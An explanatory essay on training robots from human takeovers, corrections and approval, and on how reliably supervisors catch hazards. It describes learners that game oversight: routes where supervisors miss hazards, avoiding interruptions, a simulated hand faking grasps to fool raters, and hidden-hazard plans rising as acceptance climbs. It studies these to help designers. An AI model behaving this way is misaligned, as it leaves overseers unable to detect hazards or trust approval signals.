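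Reinforcement learning carries the penalty for a takeover back to earlier movements. Suppose the arm makes 20 movements a second, the penalty is −1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. A movement one second before the penalised one has a return of $-0.95^{20}$, or −0.36. Three seconds before, the return is −0.05, so training would barely discourage a bad choice of route made then. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return at three seconds would be −0.55. Harmless movements between the bad choice and the takeover also receive some of the penalty, and the program needs many runs to learn which movements tend to end in takeovers.

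Unlike TAMER, RLIF does not account for the supervisor's reaction time. If the supervisor takes half a second to react, RLIF assigns the −1 to the tenth movement after the mistake, when the robot may already have begun to correct itself.

In simulated tests, the people who took over were programs of varying skill. The scores below are for the least skilled, on a scale where 100 is the level of a reference expert:

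| Task | Skill of the intervener | HG-DAgger | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

With good timing, a robot could far surpass the program that corrected it. But the timing came from an unusually good source. The simulated intervener chose its own movements badly, yet it had a separate estimate of how good each movement was, $Q^{\text{ref}}$, and used that to decide when to step in:

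$$P(\text{intervene}) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(\text{intervener's action}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(\text{robot's action}) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\beta$ set to a value such as 0.95, the simulated expert intervened on nearly every robot movement that was worse than the expert's own by more than the margin $\delta$. The robot performed worse when Luo and colleagues made $Q^{\text{ref}}$, the value estimate used to compare the movements, less accurate.

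Their mathematical guarantee also depends on this estimate:

$$V^* - V \;\le\; \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one. $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of acting by the standard the person judges by, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the person's own performance, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from these two. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the person's own performance. RLIF therefore helps someone who recognises bad parking but can't park. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards that play no part in the person's standard.

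The method also worked with a human operator. A real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of clearance, with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success.

Other methods learn from both when a person takes over and what the person then does. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, penalise a self-driving policy when the driver has to take over and also train it to copy what the driver did. Because some drivers are tired or unskilled, the program compares the estimated value of the driver's action with that of the policy's own choice, and replays the example more often if the driver's was better. An action rated 1 point better adds 2.7 to an example's priority, and one rated 1 point worse adds 0.37.

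In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) train the robot's value estimate every 0.2 seconds during a takeover, towards +1 for the person's command and −1 for the command the robot would have given. Movements that nobody interrupts are not labelled directly. Their values come from the discounted value of what follows, so a movement that leads towards trouble gets a lower value. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned a task in under 15 minutes. One task was to move forward without hitting anything, including a person who might suddenly step in the way.

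Xia and colleagues, who train vision-language-action models on good and bad actions, place the labels differently again:

| Method | Robot's steps before the takeover | Steps under human control | Steps that nobody interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Copied | Discarded |
| RLIF | −1 for the last one | 0 | 0 |
| Peng and colleagues | No direct label | +1 for the person's action, −1 for the robot's | No direct label |
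| Xia and colleagues | Last ten marked bad | Marked good | Marked good |

Suppose the arm chooses a route over a plastic bottle, and three seconds later the supervisor takes the controls and steers around it. A robot trained with HG-DAgger learns to swerve when it is close to the bottle. Under Xia and colleagues' labels, the last half second before the takeover counts as bad, but the choice of route counts as good because nobody objected to it at the time. RLIF can attribute the takeover to the choice of route, but only with a discount factor near 1 and enough runs.

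None of these labels shows what would have happened without the takeover. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, estimate this for simulated driving after the data have been collected. One network predicts the next state and reward, another predicts whether the car would have crashed, and the program compares the predicted run with the driver's real one. Their drivers took over at fixed intervals, so the timing did not reflect the drivers' judgement. If the predictions were accurate, the same method could show which of a nervous supervisor's takeovers were unnecessary.

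### A car that learned to avoid being stopped

A robot whose only reward is −1 for each takeover can get a perfect score by standing still, as long as nobody takes over. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Learning to Drive in a Day* by rewarding their car, a Renault Twizy, for forward speed. There was no penalty when the safety driver took control, but the attempt ended, so the car lost any reward it might have earned by continuing.

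The discount factor was 0.9. If the car receives a reward of 1 at every step, driving on without a takeover is worth 10, while a takeover after five more steps reduces that to 4.1. Standing still is worth nothing, so the reward favours moving and avoiding whatever makes the driver take over.

The car used one camera and no map to learn to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road, at no more than 10 km/h. In the best run, the system first compressed the camera image into a short list of numbers. After 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes and less than 200 metres of driving, the car covered the whole stretch without a takeover. A version that used the raw image took 37 minutes and still needed one takeover. A car that just drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

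The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as when other drivers wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues gave the safety driver an "undo" command, which removed the attempt and restored the policy to its earlier state. Without it, the car might have learned to avoid stretches of road where it had once met traffic.

They also describe two weaknesses of the reward. A car that chooses its own route may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain, because that is where takeovers happen. As the car improves, takeovers also become rare, so it has less to learn from. A supervisor who has watched a hundred clean runs may also be less ready to step in, so the few remaining judgements can be less reliable.

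### Robots that train with a person at the controls

Many recent systems use takeovers as data but judge success separately. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. For each task, the researchers train a classifier on about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier's output is the main reward, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. A person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and corrects it with a 3D mouse.

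The program keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for practice, and draws equally from both. The robot's own steps go only into the practice store, while corrections go into both, so the program trains on each correction more often. A takeover carries no penalty. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves.

The robots learned to insert memory cards, fit a car dashboard, assemble a shelf and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The robots succeeded in every reported test, while policies that imitated a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7%. The robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies, but none of these figures measure safety.

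HIL-SERL has the opposite problem to the one a penalty causes. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long corrections that end in success, because the program then overestimates how good the robot's situation was. Suppose the arm tilts the pan dangerously, and the supervisor takes over and sets it down safely 40 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a program that credits each step with the discounted reward that followed would give the tilt 0.67 of the final reward. It would rate tilting the pan highly because a person has always rescued the pan afterwards.

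RECAP, the method behind the laundry-folding and espresso-making robots, doesn't use the number of takeovers as its reward either. Amin and colleagues turn each advantage estimate into a "yes" or "no" by comparing it with a cut-off, then ask the policy for "yes" actions when the robot is working. An earlier method always set the cut-off at zero and pushed the policy more strongly towards "yes" at run time. Amin and colleagues say that strong pushing can lead to aggressive behaviour.

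Watching a robot all day takes up a person's time, so some systems let the robot decide when it needs help. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, while keeping human effort within a set limit. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that continuously blends the outputs of five parts, one for each phase of a pushing task: approach, line up, push, withdraw and return. If the blend is uncertain because the robot is passing from one phase to the next, the robot continues. If the uncertainty involves phases that don't follow each other, or lasts too long, the robot stops and asks for help.

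The robot completed 84% of runs on one task and 78% on the other, compared with 62% and 52% for a version that asked whenever the blend was uncertain. Both versions learned from roughly two minutes of human control per task. The robot had no collisions in 50 runs of each task, though its true collision rate could still be as high as 6%. The starting policy had collided in only 3 of 50 runs on one task and 4 of 50 on the other, so the improvement could be chance.

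When the robot decides when to ask for help, an uninterrupted run means only that its uncertainty stayed low. Heo and colleagues state that their measure of uncertainty isn't a safety certificate. A robot with low uncertainty about a route over the plastic bottle will not ask about it.

### Fewer stops, more hazards

Robotics researchers often treat a falling number of takeovers as progress. Peng and colleagues aim for a policy that minimises human intervention. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares four correction-based methods on five real tasks, measures human intervention alongside success and efficiency. Counting takeovers makes sense as a measure of progress if supervisors catch nearly every hazard, or at least the same share of hazards under every policy.

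Suppose two policies each carry the hot pan a hundred times. Policy A takes a route in full view of the camera and meets 10 hazards, of which the supervisor catches 9. Policy B passes behind the kettle and meets 12 hazards, of which the supervisor catches 3:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards met | 10 | 12 |
| Hazards caught, and so takeovers | 9 | 3 |
| Hazards nobody noticed | 1 | 9 |
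| Total reward at −1 per takeover | −9 | −3 |

Counting takeovers favours policy B, even though it meets more hazards than policy A and leaves nine unnoticed rather than one. If $h$ is the number of hazards and $c$ the share the supervisor catches, the penalty is $hc$ and the number of unnoticed hazards is $h(1-c)$. A learner can reduce the penalty by lowering $h$, which is what the designer wants, or by lowering $c$. Both changes appear in the program's data as fewer takeovers, so it can't distinguish them.

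Further training can widen the gap. If policy B learns to avoid the three hazards that the supervisor catches and changes nothing else, it will still meet nine unnoticed hazards. Its record will be perfect, just like that of a policy that met no hazards. The robot can learn this without intending to hide anything, by trying both routes and being interrupted less often on one. Supervisors miss hazards for several reasons besides a blocked view, and these reasons affect every form of approval.

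Extra rewards help only partly. If both policies always deliver the pan to the slab, a reward for success adds the same amount to each, and B still scores higher. In HIL-SERL, takeovers carry no penalty, so the reward does not directly favour B, but it does not favour A either as long as the classifier passes both.

A robot can also avoid takeovers by doing nothing. If the arm stays at the hob, it meets no hazards in transit and nobody has to take over, though staying still isn't safe if the oil in the pan is smoking. Under a penalty for takeovers alone, doing nothing scores a total of 0, which beats both policies. Whether RLIF would prevent this depends on the supervisor. In RLIF's simulations, the intervener steps in whenever its own action would be sufficiently better than the robot's, so it would presumably interrupt an idle robot too. A human supervisor might take over from an arm that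 has been still for a minute, or might leave it alone.

### How large should the penalty be?

A designer can combine a reward for the job with a penalty for takeovers. Suppose the arm can take a fast route worth 10 or a careful route worth 6. The supervisor takes over in 20% of runs on the fast route and 5% on the careful one, and a takeover ends the run without the reward. With a penalty of size $P$, the expected totals are:

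$$\text{fast: } 8 - 0.2P \qquad \text{careful: } 5.7 - 0.05P \qquad \text{stay at the hob: } 0$$

For penalties below about 15, the robot takes the fast route. Between 15 and 114 it takes the careful one, and above 114 it stays at the hob. A designer who only wants fewer takeovers could keep raising the penalty until the robot stops working. If the supervisor can't see the dangers on the fast route, the takeover rate there is 0%, so that route remains worth 10 however large the penalty is.

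Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give guarantees for a similar design in which a program intervenes instead of a person. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy that must be safe but need not be useful. It could, for example, set the pan down at once. Before each action, the program estimates how much more likely the action is to lead to an unsafe state than the backup would be. If the increase is above a threshold, the backup takes over. For the learner, the run ends there with a penalty of −1, while ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1.

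They prove two limits on what the learner ends up with:

$$V^{*} - V \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_G + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{risk} \le \text{risk of the backup} + \varepsilon$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the value of the policy the designer chooses for comparison, $P_G$ is the probability that this policy would trigger an intervention, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner falls short of the best result in the altered problem. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if a good policy would trigger the rule with probability 0.05, the learner may lose up to 10% of that maximum, plus $\varepsilon$. A stricter rule protects the robot during training but blocks more of the useful routes.

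The safety guarantee also applies after training, when the learner acts without the backup. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe runs during training than standard methods. The proof requires engineers to know in advance which states are unsafe and to have a backup that is safe from the starting position with high probability, and a human supervisor provides neither. If the list of unsafe states omits a pan against a towel, the guarantee doesn't cover it. A rule based on the robot's own sensors does avoid the lapses that occur when a human supervisor gets tired or looks away.

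### Learners that ignore interruptions

A designer might instead want a robot that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although going out was not a mistake.

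Whether the robot learns to stay inside depends on its learning rule. Suppose fetching outside is worth 1 and sorting inside is worth 0.8. Rain interrupts half the trips outside, and a robot that has been carried in earns only 0.4. An algorithm called Sarsa values a step by the action that actually follows it, even if a person forces that action on the robot. It values going outside at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, which is less than 0.8, so the robot stays in. Q-learning values a step by the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it. It values going outside at 1, so the robot keeps going out.

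Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too. The proof covers what the robot learns in the long run, in a world with a limited number of states that it can fully observe. The robot must also keep trying every action often enough, so people can't interrupt it every time. The interruption must change only what the robot does, without adding a penalty or ending the run. Kendall and colleagues' car uses a learning rule related to Q-learning, but it learns to avoid takeovers because a takeover sets all later reward to zero.

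Indifference suits interruptions that aren't the robot's fault, like the rain or the traffic on the private road. It suits the pan example poorly. If the supervisor keeps stopping the arm on its way over the plastic bottle, an indifferent robot will keep choosing that route, because it values the route as if nobody were going to step in. To change this, the designer has to make some stops count, which gives the robot a reason to avoid those stops by any means available. Kendall and colleagues let the safety driver, who could undo an attempt, decide which stops counted. A supervisor with only a stop button can't indicate which kind of stop it was.

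## How well does a supervisor's acceptance track safety?

A supervisor who judges a robot can wrongly accept a hazardous action or wrongly reject a safe one. People make both mistakes even with a robot that has never learned from approval, and a robot trained on approval can later learn to exploit the wrong acceptances.

### Why a high acceptance rate says little

Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 places for the hot pan, of which 20 are hazardous:

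| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe places | 960 | 20 | 980 |
| Hazardous places | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The supervisor accepts 97% of the proposals, and 99% of the accepted places are safe, but the supervisor also accepts 10 of the 20 hazards. The acceptance rate would be the same if the supervisor had refused all 20 hazards and 10 safe places, or no hazards and 30 safe places. Someone who accepted every proposal without looking would be right in 980 cases, compared with 970 for this supervisor.

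If $p$ is the share of proposals that are hazardous, $m$ the share of hazards the supervisor wrongly accepts and $f$ the share of safe proposals the supervisor wrongly rejects, then:

$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In the table, this comes to 1%. When hazards are rare, the result is small whatever the supervisor does, and it would be only 2% for the person who never looks. The miss rate $m$ separates a good supervisor from a useless one, but measuring it requires someone who knows which proposals were hazardous, as well as many hazards. A supervisor who misses 10 out of 20 hazards could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

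### Supervising an arm that often fails

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake with a real robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm try 64 times to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could push it elsewhere if it was going wrong. They believed the arm was learning from them, but its movements were fixed. Without correction, it would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half.

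| | Arm right 25% of the time | Arm right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

On average, each person missed about five failures with the poor arm and fewer than one with the good arm. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would trust the better arm and let its mistakes pass. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but let a clumsy one continue until it is clearly about to fail.

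These supervisors did well, and the conditions helped them. They stood next to the arm, had nothing else to do, and expected to earn more for each success. A shape in the wrong hole is also easy to recognise. Even the better arm failed in a quarter of its attempts, which regularly reminded supervisors that it could fail. A robot that people would allow near a hot pan should fail much less often, so its supervisors could more easily forget that it can.

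### Rare hazards are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, studied it in drivers who watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each one showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, half of the clips in one session and 4% in the other contained a hazard. Drivers missed hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare. This was true even of the quarter of the clips that 48 other drivers had rated most dangerous.

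The drivers seem to have raised their standard for what counted as a hazard. On a scale from 0 for very safe to 1 for very hazardous, the level at which they were equally likely to answer "hazard" or "no hazard" rose by 0.30 when hazards were rare and they got feedback after each clip on whether they had been right. Without that feedback, it rose by 0.13. Presumably, people who keep hearing that "no hazard" was correct become readier to say it. The supervisor of a careful robot gets the same kind of feedback each time an accepted placement turns out fine. In one experiment, the researchers warned half of the drivers about the effect beforehand, but the warning made no difference.

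The pan's supervisor has longer than a third of a second to look at a proposed spot, so these miss rates don't apply directly. But the effect also appears in slower work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets, and radiologists up to 30%. The people who supervised the robot arm may have done so much better because failures weren't rare with either version of the arm.

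### Hidden hazards and late reactions

A supervisor can't see a towel that the camera doesn't show, however closely they watch. Partly automated cars have a related problem called silent failures, in which the car fails to detect a hazard or plans a path into it, and gives no warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six such failures each in a simulator. Some hazards were in plain view, while others started out hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. One group saw boxes on the windscreen around the objects the car had detected, another saw the path the car planned to take, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it.

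The boxes increased drivers' awareness of the situation most, whereas the planned path increased their trust most. The mark on the pan's camera picture resembles the planned path, so it may reassure the supervisor more than it informs them. A missing box is useful only to someone who can see the pedestrian and realise that the car has not detected them, but the pan's supervisor has no second view to check the camera picture against.

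A supervisor can respond too late even to a visible hazard. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond to a road hazard when every clip contained one, but 1.67 seconds when only half did. A sound marked the start of the hazard in both cases. The two figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. A robot arm moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel about 8 centimetres in the shorter time and 50 in the longer. SPARC waits two seconds for a correction, which would leave little margin for anyone slower than the 1.67-second average.

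People react less well the longer they supervise. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, drivers who monitor a car for a long time lose track of the road and of what the car is doing, and may not have time to catch up in an emergency. *Preface to the Special Issue* describes the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its backup driver was watching television on her phone.

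### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In studies of aviation and monitoring, it led people to miss problems the system had not flagged and to follow wrong advice. Researchers use "complacency" for the closely related lapse of checking a machine too rarely.

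*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to become complacent with a highly reliable system. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. This seems to contradict the robot-arm study, where people missed fewer failures by the better arm. Both findings can be right if people are demanding of a machine they have recently seen fail but stop checking one they have never seen fail. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators who underestimate the chance of an error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. A household robot would fall between that rate and one failure in four attempts, and there is little evidence about how well people supervise robots in this range.

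Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Those four gave experts tasks that matched their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend and had good reason to finish quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers also adjusted to danger. Their average trust rating for an automated car was 3.77 on a high-risk drive and 5.72 on a low-risk one. A supervisor might therefore watch a robot more closely when it handles a hot pan than a cold one, if they know the pan is hot.

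### The fiftieth request

Asking for confirmation before each action avoids relying on silence, but it creates many requests. The best data on how people respond to these requests come from software. They are only a comparison here, because nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for robots at work. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how constant permission requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

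Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The acceptance rate in the pan table is the same, and that rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless or have little to refuse. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

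Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most of the requests and that blocked 89% of the same commands. Its testers resembled the online workers in the automation-bias studies, since they were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so real users might do better. Some of the decline over a session may reflect which testers were still answering after 50 requests, and not only growing fatigue. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the automatic check refused, so the experiment measures only wrong acceptances. Still, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, and real users could do much better than that and still miss most of them.

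The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read a plan more carefully than a single command. They may also find more to disagree with, because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted. If careful reading explains much of the difference, a robot should ask its supervisor once about the whole route of the pan instead of about each movement.

### Praise that was never a verdict

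The errors so far come from people misjudging an action, but people also press "good" for reasons other than judging it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, watched 18 people train the virtual robot in Sophie's Kitchen, the simulated cake-baking task that Senft and colleagues later used to test SPARC. Participants could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers told participants that these rewards were feedback and that they could not tell the robot what to do.

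Many of them tried anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. No correct sequence of steps includes a reason to praise that, so the researchers took it as a hint about what to pick up next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object the robot had used. The program could not interpret hints, and it credited each reward to what the robot had just done. In the pan example, a supervisor might press "good" to encourage the arm towards the slab while the arm is passing over a plastic bottle, and the program would record approval of the route over the bottle.

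On average, 69.8% of people's rewards were also positive, and most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on criticism because the robot didn't visibly react to it. Either way, a positive reward was only weak evidence of correct behaviour and gave no evidence of safety.

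The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. People apparently gave more because they realised that their feedback was working, but people can be wrong about that. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that people use a robot's behaviour to judge whether it is learning. In some of the studies, people exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing for robots that were not learning at all.

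### What makes acceptance more reliable

Giving people a separate way to guide the robot, such as pointing at the next object, would keep hints out of the record of approvals. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* recommends that a robot use its gaze to show what it is about to do, so that people can form an accurate idea of how it works and give it better feedback. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as more likely when a machine doesn't explain its behaviour, so explanations may also help counter it.

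A well-chosen question can draw a person's attention to something they have overlooked. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to demonstrations. If someone shows a robot arm several times how to carry a cup, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at varying distances, either they don't care about the laptop or they weren't thinking about it. The program looks for features that vary this much, tells the person it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In tests with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than without guidance. The study didn't involve approval or rejection, but the same kind of question could remind someone supervising a robot with a pan to think about towels, provided that "distance to a towel" was on the program's list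 of features.

Questions can also mislead the person who answers them. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible about height, it may show one motion that stacks the dishes and one that doesn't, and the person concludes that it hasn't learned where to stack them. When the researchers had the robot choose questions partly to reveal what it had learned, it learned just as quickly and people understood it better. A more accurate picture of the robot's weak points helps a supervisor decide what to check.

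Asking the supervisor less often should help with both fatigue and the rarity of hazards, as long as the robot asks about the right cases. KnowNo, for instance, asks only when its planner is unsure. Suppose a filter sends the supervisor only the 100 most doubtful of the 1,000 pan placements, and these include 16 of the 20 hazards. Hazards now make up 16% of what the supervisor sees instead of 2%, but four hazards go ahead unreviewed. The supervisor caught 10 hazards when reviewing every proposal, so the filter reduces the number that get through only if the supervisor now catches more than 10 of the 16 (62.5%). If the supervisor still catches only half, 12 hazards get through instead of 10.

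Engineers could also plant hazards to keep supervisors alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. For a robot's supervisor, that means wrongly rejecting more safe actions, which may be acceptable when the robot handles a hot pan but not every time it handles a cup or plate.

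A supervisor who notices a hazard also needs an easy way to act on it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues had 24 drivers steer around a motorcyclist that a simulated car had failed to detect. Drivers felt less in control when the steering wheel resisted them, and more in control when it gently guided them where they already wanted to go. All the drivers came from one university community, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary.

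### What European law asks of the supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it or to override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the machine too much. Awareness may not be enough, since the warning about rare hazards didn't help the drivers who received it.

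The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Whether a particular kitchen robot counts as high-risk depends on its function and on which product laws cover it.

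Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum miss rate, so a developer can provide a clear display, a manual and a stop button without showing that supervisors catch any particular share of hazards. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks can catch one person's lapse of attention, but they would do little to catch a hazard outside the camera's view if both people relied on the same camera.

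## Why can training for approval produce behaviour that only looks right?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of its attempts looked better. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as one of the method's difficulties.

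The raters watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. The program fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the robot to score well with it, and then showed the raters more pairs, selecting those where its predictions of their choices were least certain. The fake grasp presumably only had to beat the alternatives, since nobody had to say that it was good enough. On screen, a hand that covers an object looks more like a grasp than a hand that misses it by a few centimetres.

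People also judged very little of what the robot did. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the announcement, that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's experience. In another task, a simulated backflip, a person gave about 900 judgements in under an hour while the program practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The reward model scored everything else, so raters' mistakes on a few clips could affect those scores too.

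The researchers dealt with the fake grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. OpenAI gives the case as an example and doesn't report how often such behaviour occurs, so it is evidence only that it can happen.

The hand did not have to intend any of this. A robot can likewise learn to favour a route behind the kettle simply because people interrupt it less often there. Once a robot learns from people's judgements, their mistakes affect which hazards it produces as well as which ones they fail to catch.

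### Twenty-three rounds of acceptance

Plain acceptance can have the same effect. Suppose 90% of the plans a robot proposes for the hot pan are safe, 8% are visibly unsafe (the pan ends up half off the slab, for example) and 2% have a hidden hazard, such as a towel behind the kettle. The supervisor accepts 80% of the safe plans, 10% of the visibly unsafe ones and 95% of those with a hidden hazard.

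A supervisor may accept hidden hazards more readily than safe plans, because people refuse safe plans for many reasons, such as a long route or a pan that ends up in the way. A plan that puts the pan behind the kettle leaves the worktop clear, so the supervisor sees nothing to object to.

After each round, the program trains the robot to propose each kind of plan as often as it appeared among the accepted plans. If $p_i$ is the share of one kind of plan and $a_i$ its acceptance rate, the new share is:

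$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,a_i}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

Out of every 1,000 plans in the first round, the supervisor accepts 720 safe ones, 8 visibly unsafe ones and 19 with hidden hazards. The next round therefore starts with 96.4% safe plans, 1.1% visibly unsafe ones and 2.5% with hidden hazards. Further rounds give:

| Rounds of training | Safe | Visibly unsafe | Hidden hazard | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
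| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 75% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 89.0% | almost none | 11.0% | 82% |
| 23 | 46.4% | almost none | 53.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 4.4% | almost none | 95.6% | 94% |

In the first two rounds, the total share of unsafe plans falls from 10% to about 3%, as the designer wanted. It then starts to rise, and by round 10 it is higher than it was before training. At round 23, plans with hidden hazards begin to outnumber safe plans. The acceptance rate rises in every round, so a designer who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

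The crossover comes at round 23 because each round multiplies the ratio of hidden hazards to safe plans by $0.95/0.80 = 1.1875$. The ratio starts at 1 to 45, and after 22 rounds it has grown by a factor of about 44, just short of the 45 needed. A smaller gap in acceptance rates only delays the crossover. If the supervisor accepted hidden hazards 81% of the time, it would come at round 307.

The Kullback-Leibler penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point, can also limit this drift. After $n$ rounds, each plan's share is proportional to its original share times $a_i^n$. Training with the penalty gives the same policy if the reward is $\log a_i$ and $\beta = 1/n$. A penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ therefore gives the policy in the second row of the table, while any $\beta$ below about 0.045 lets plans with hidden hazards dominate. But the designer can't find the right stopping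 point from the acceptance rate.

The example assumes that the supervisor's acceptance rates never change, even after the first fire, and that the robot can shift freely between the three kinds of plan but never invents a fourth. A real policy is a network that generalises. If the robot's own sensors can detect the towel behind the kettle, refusals of plans near visible towels might teach it to avoid that towel too. But it might equally generalise from the accepted plans and start putting other hot things behind the kettle.

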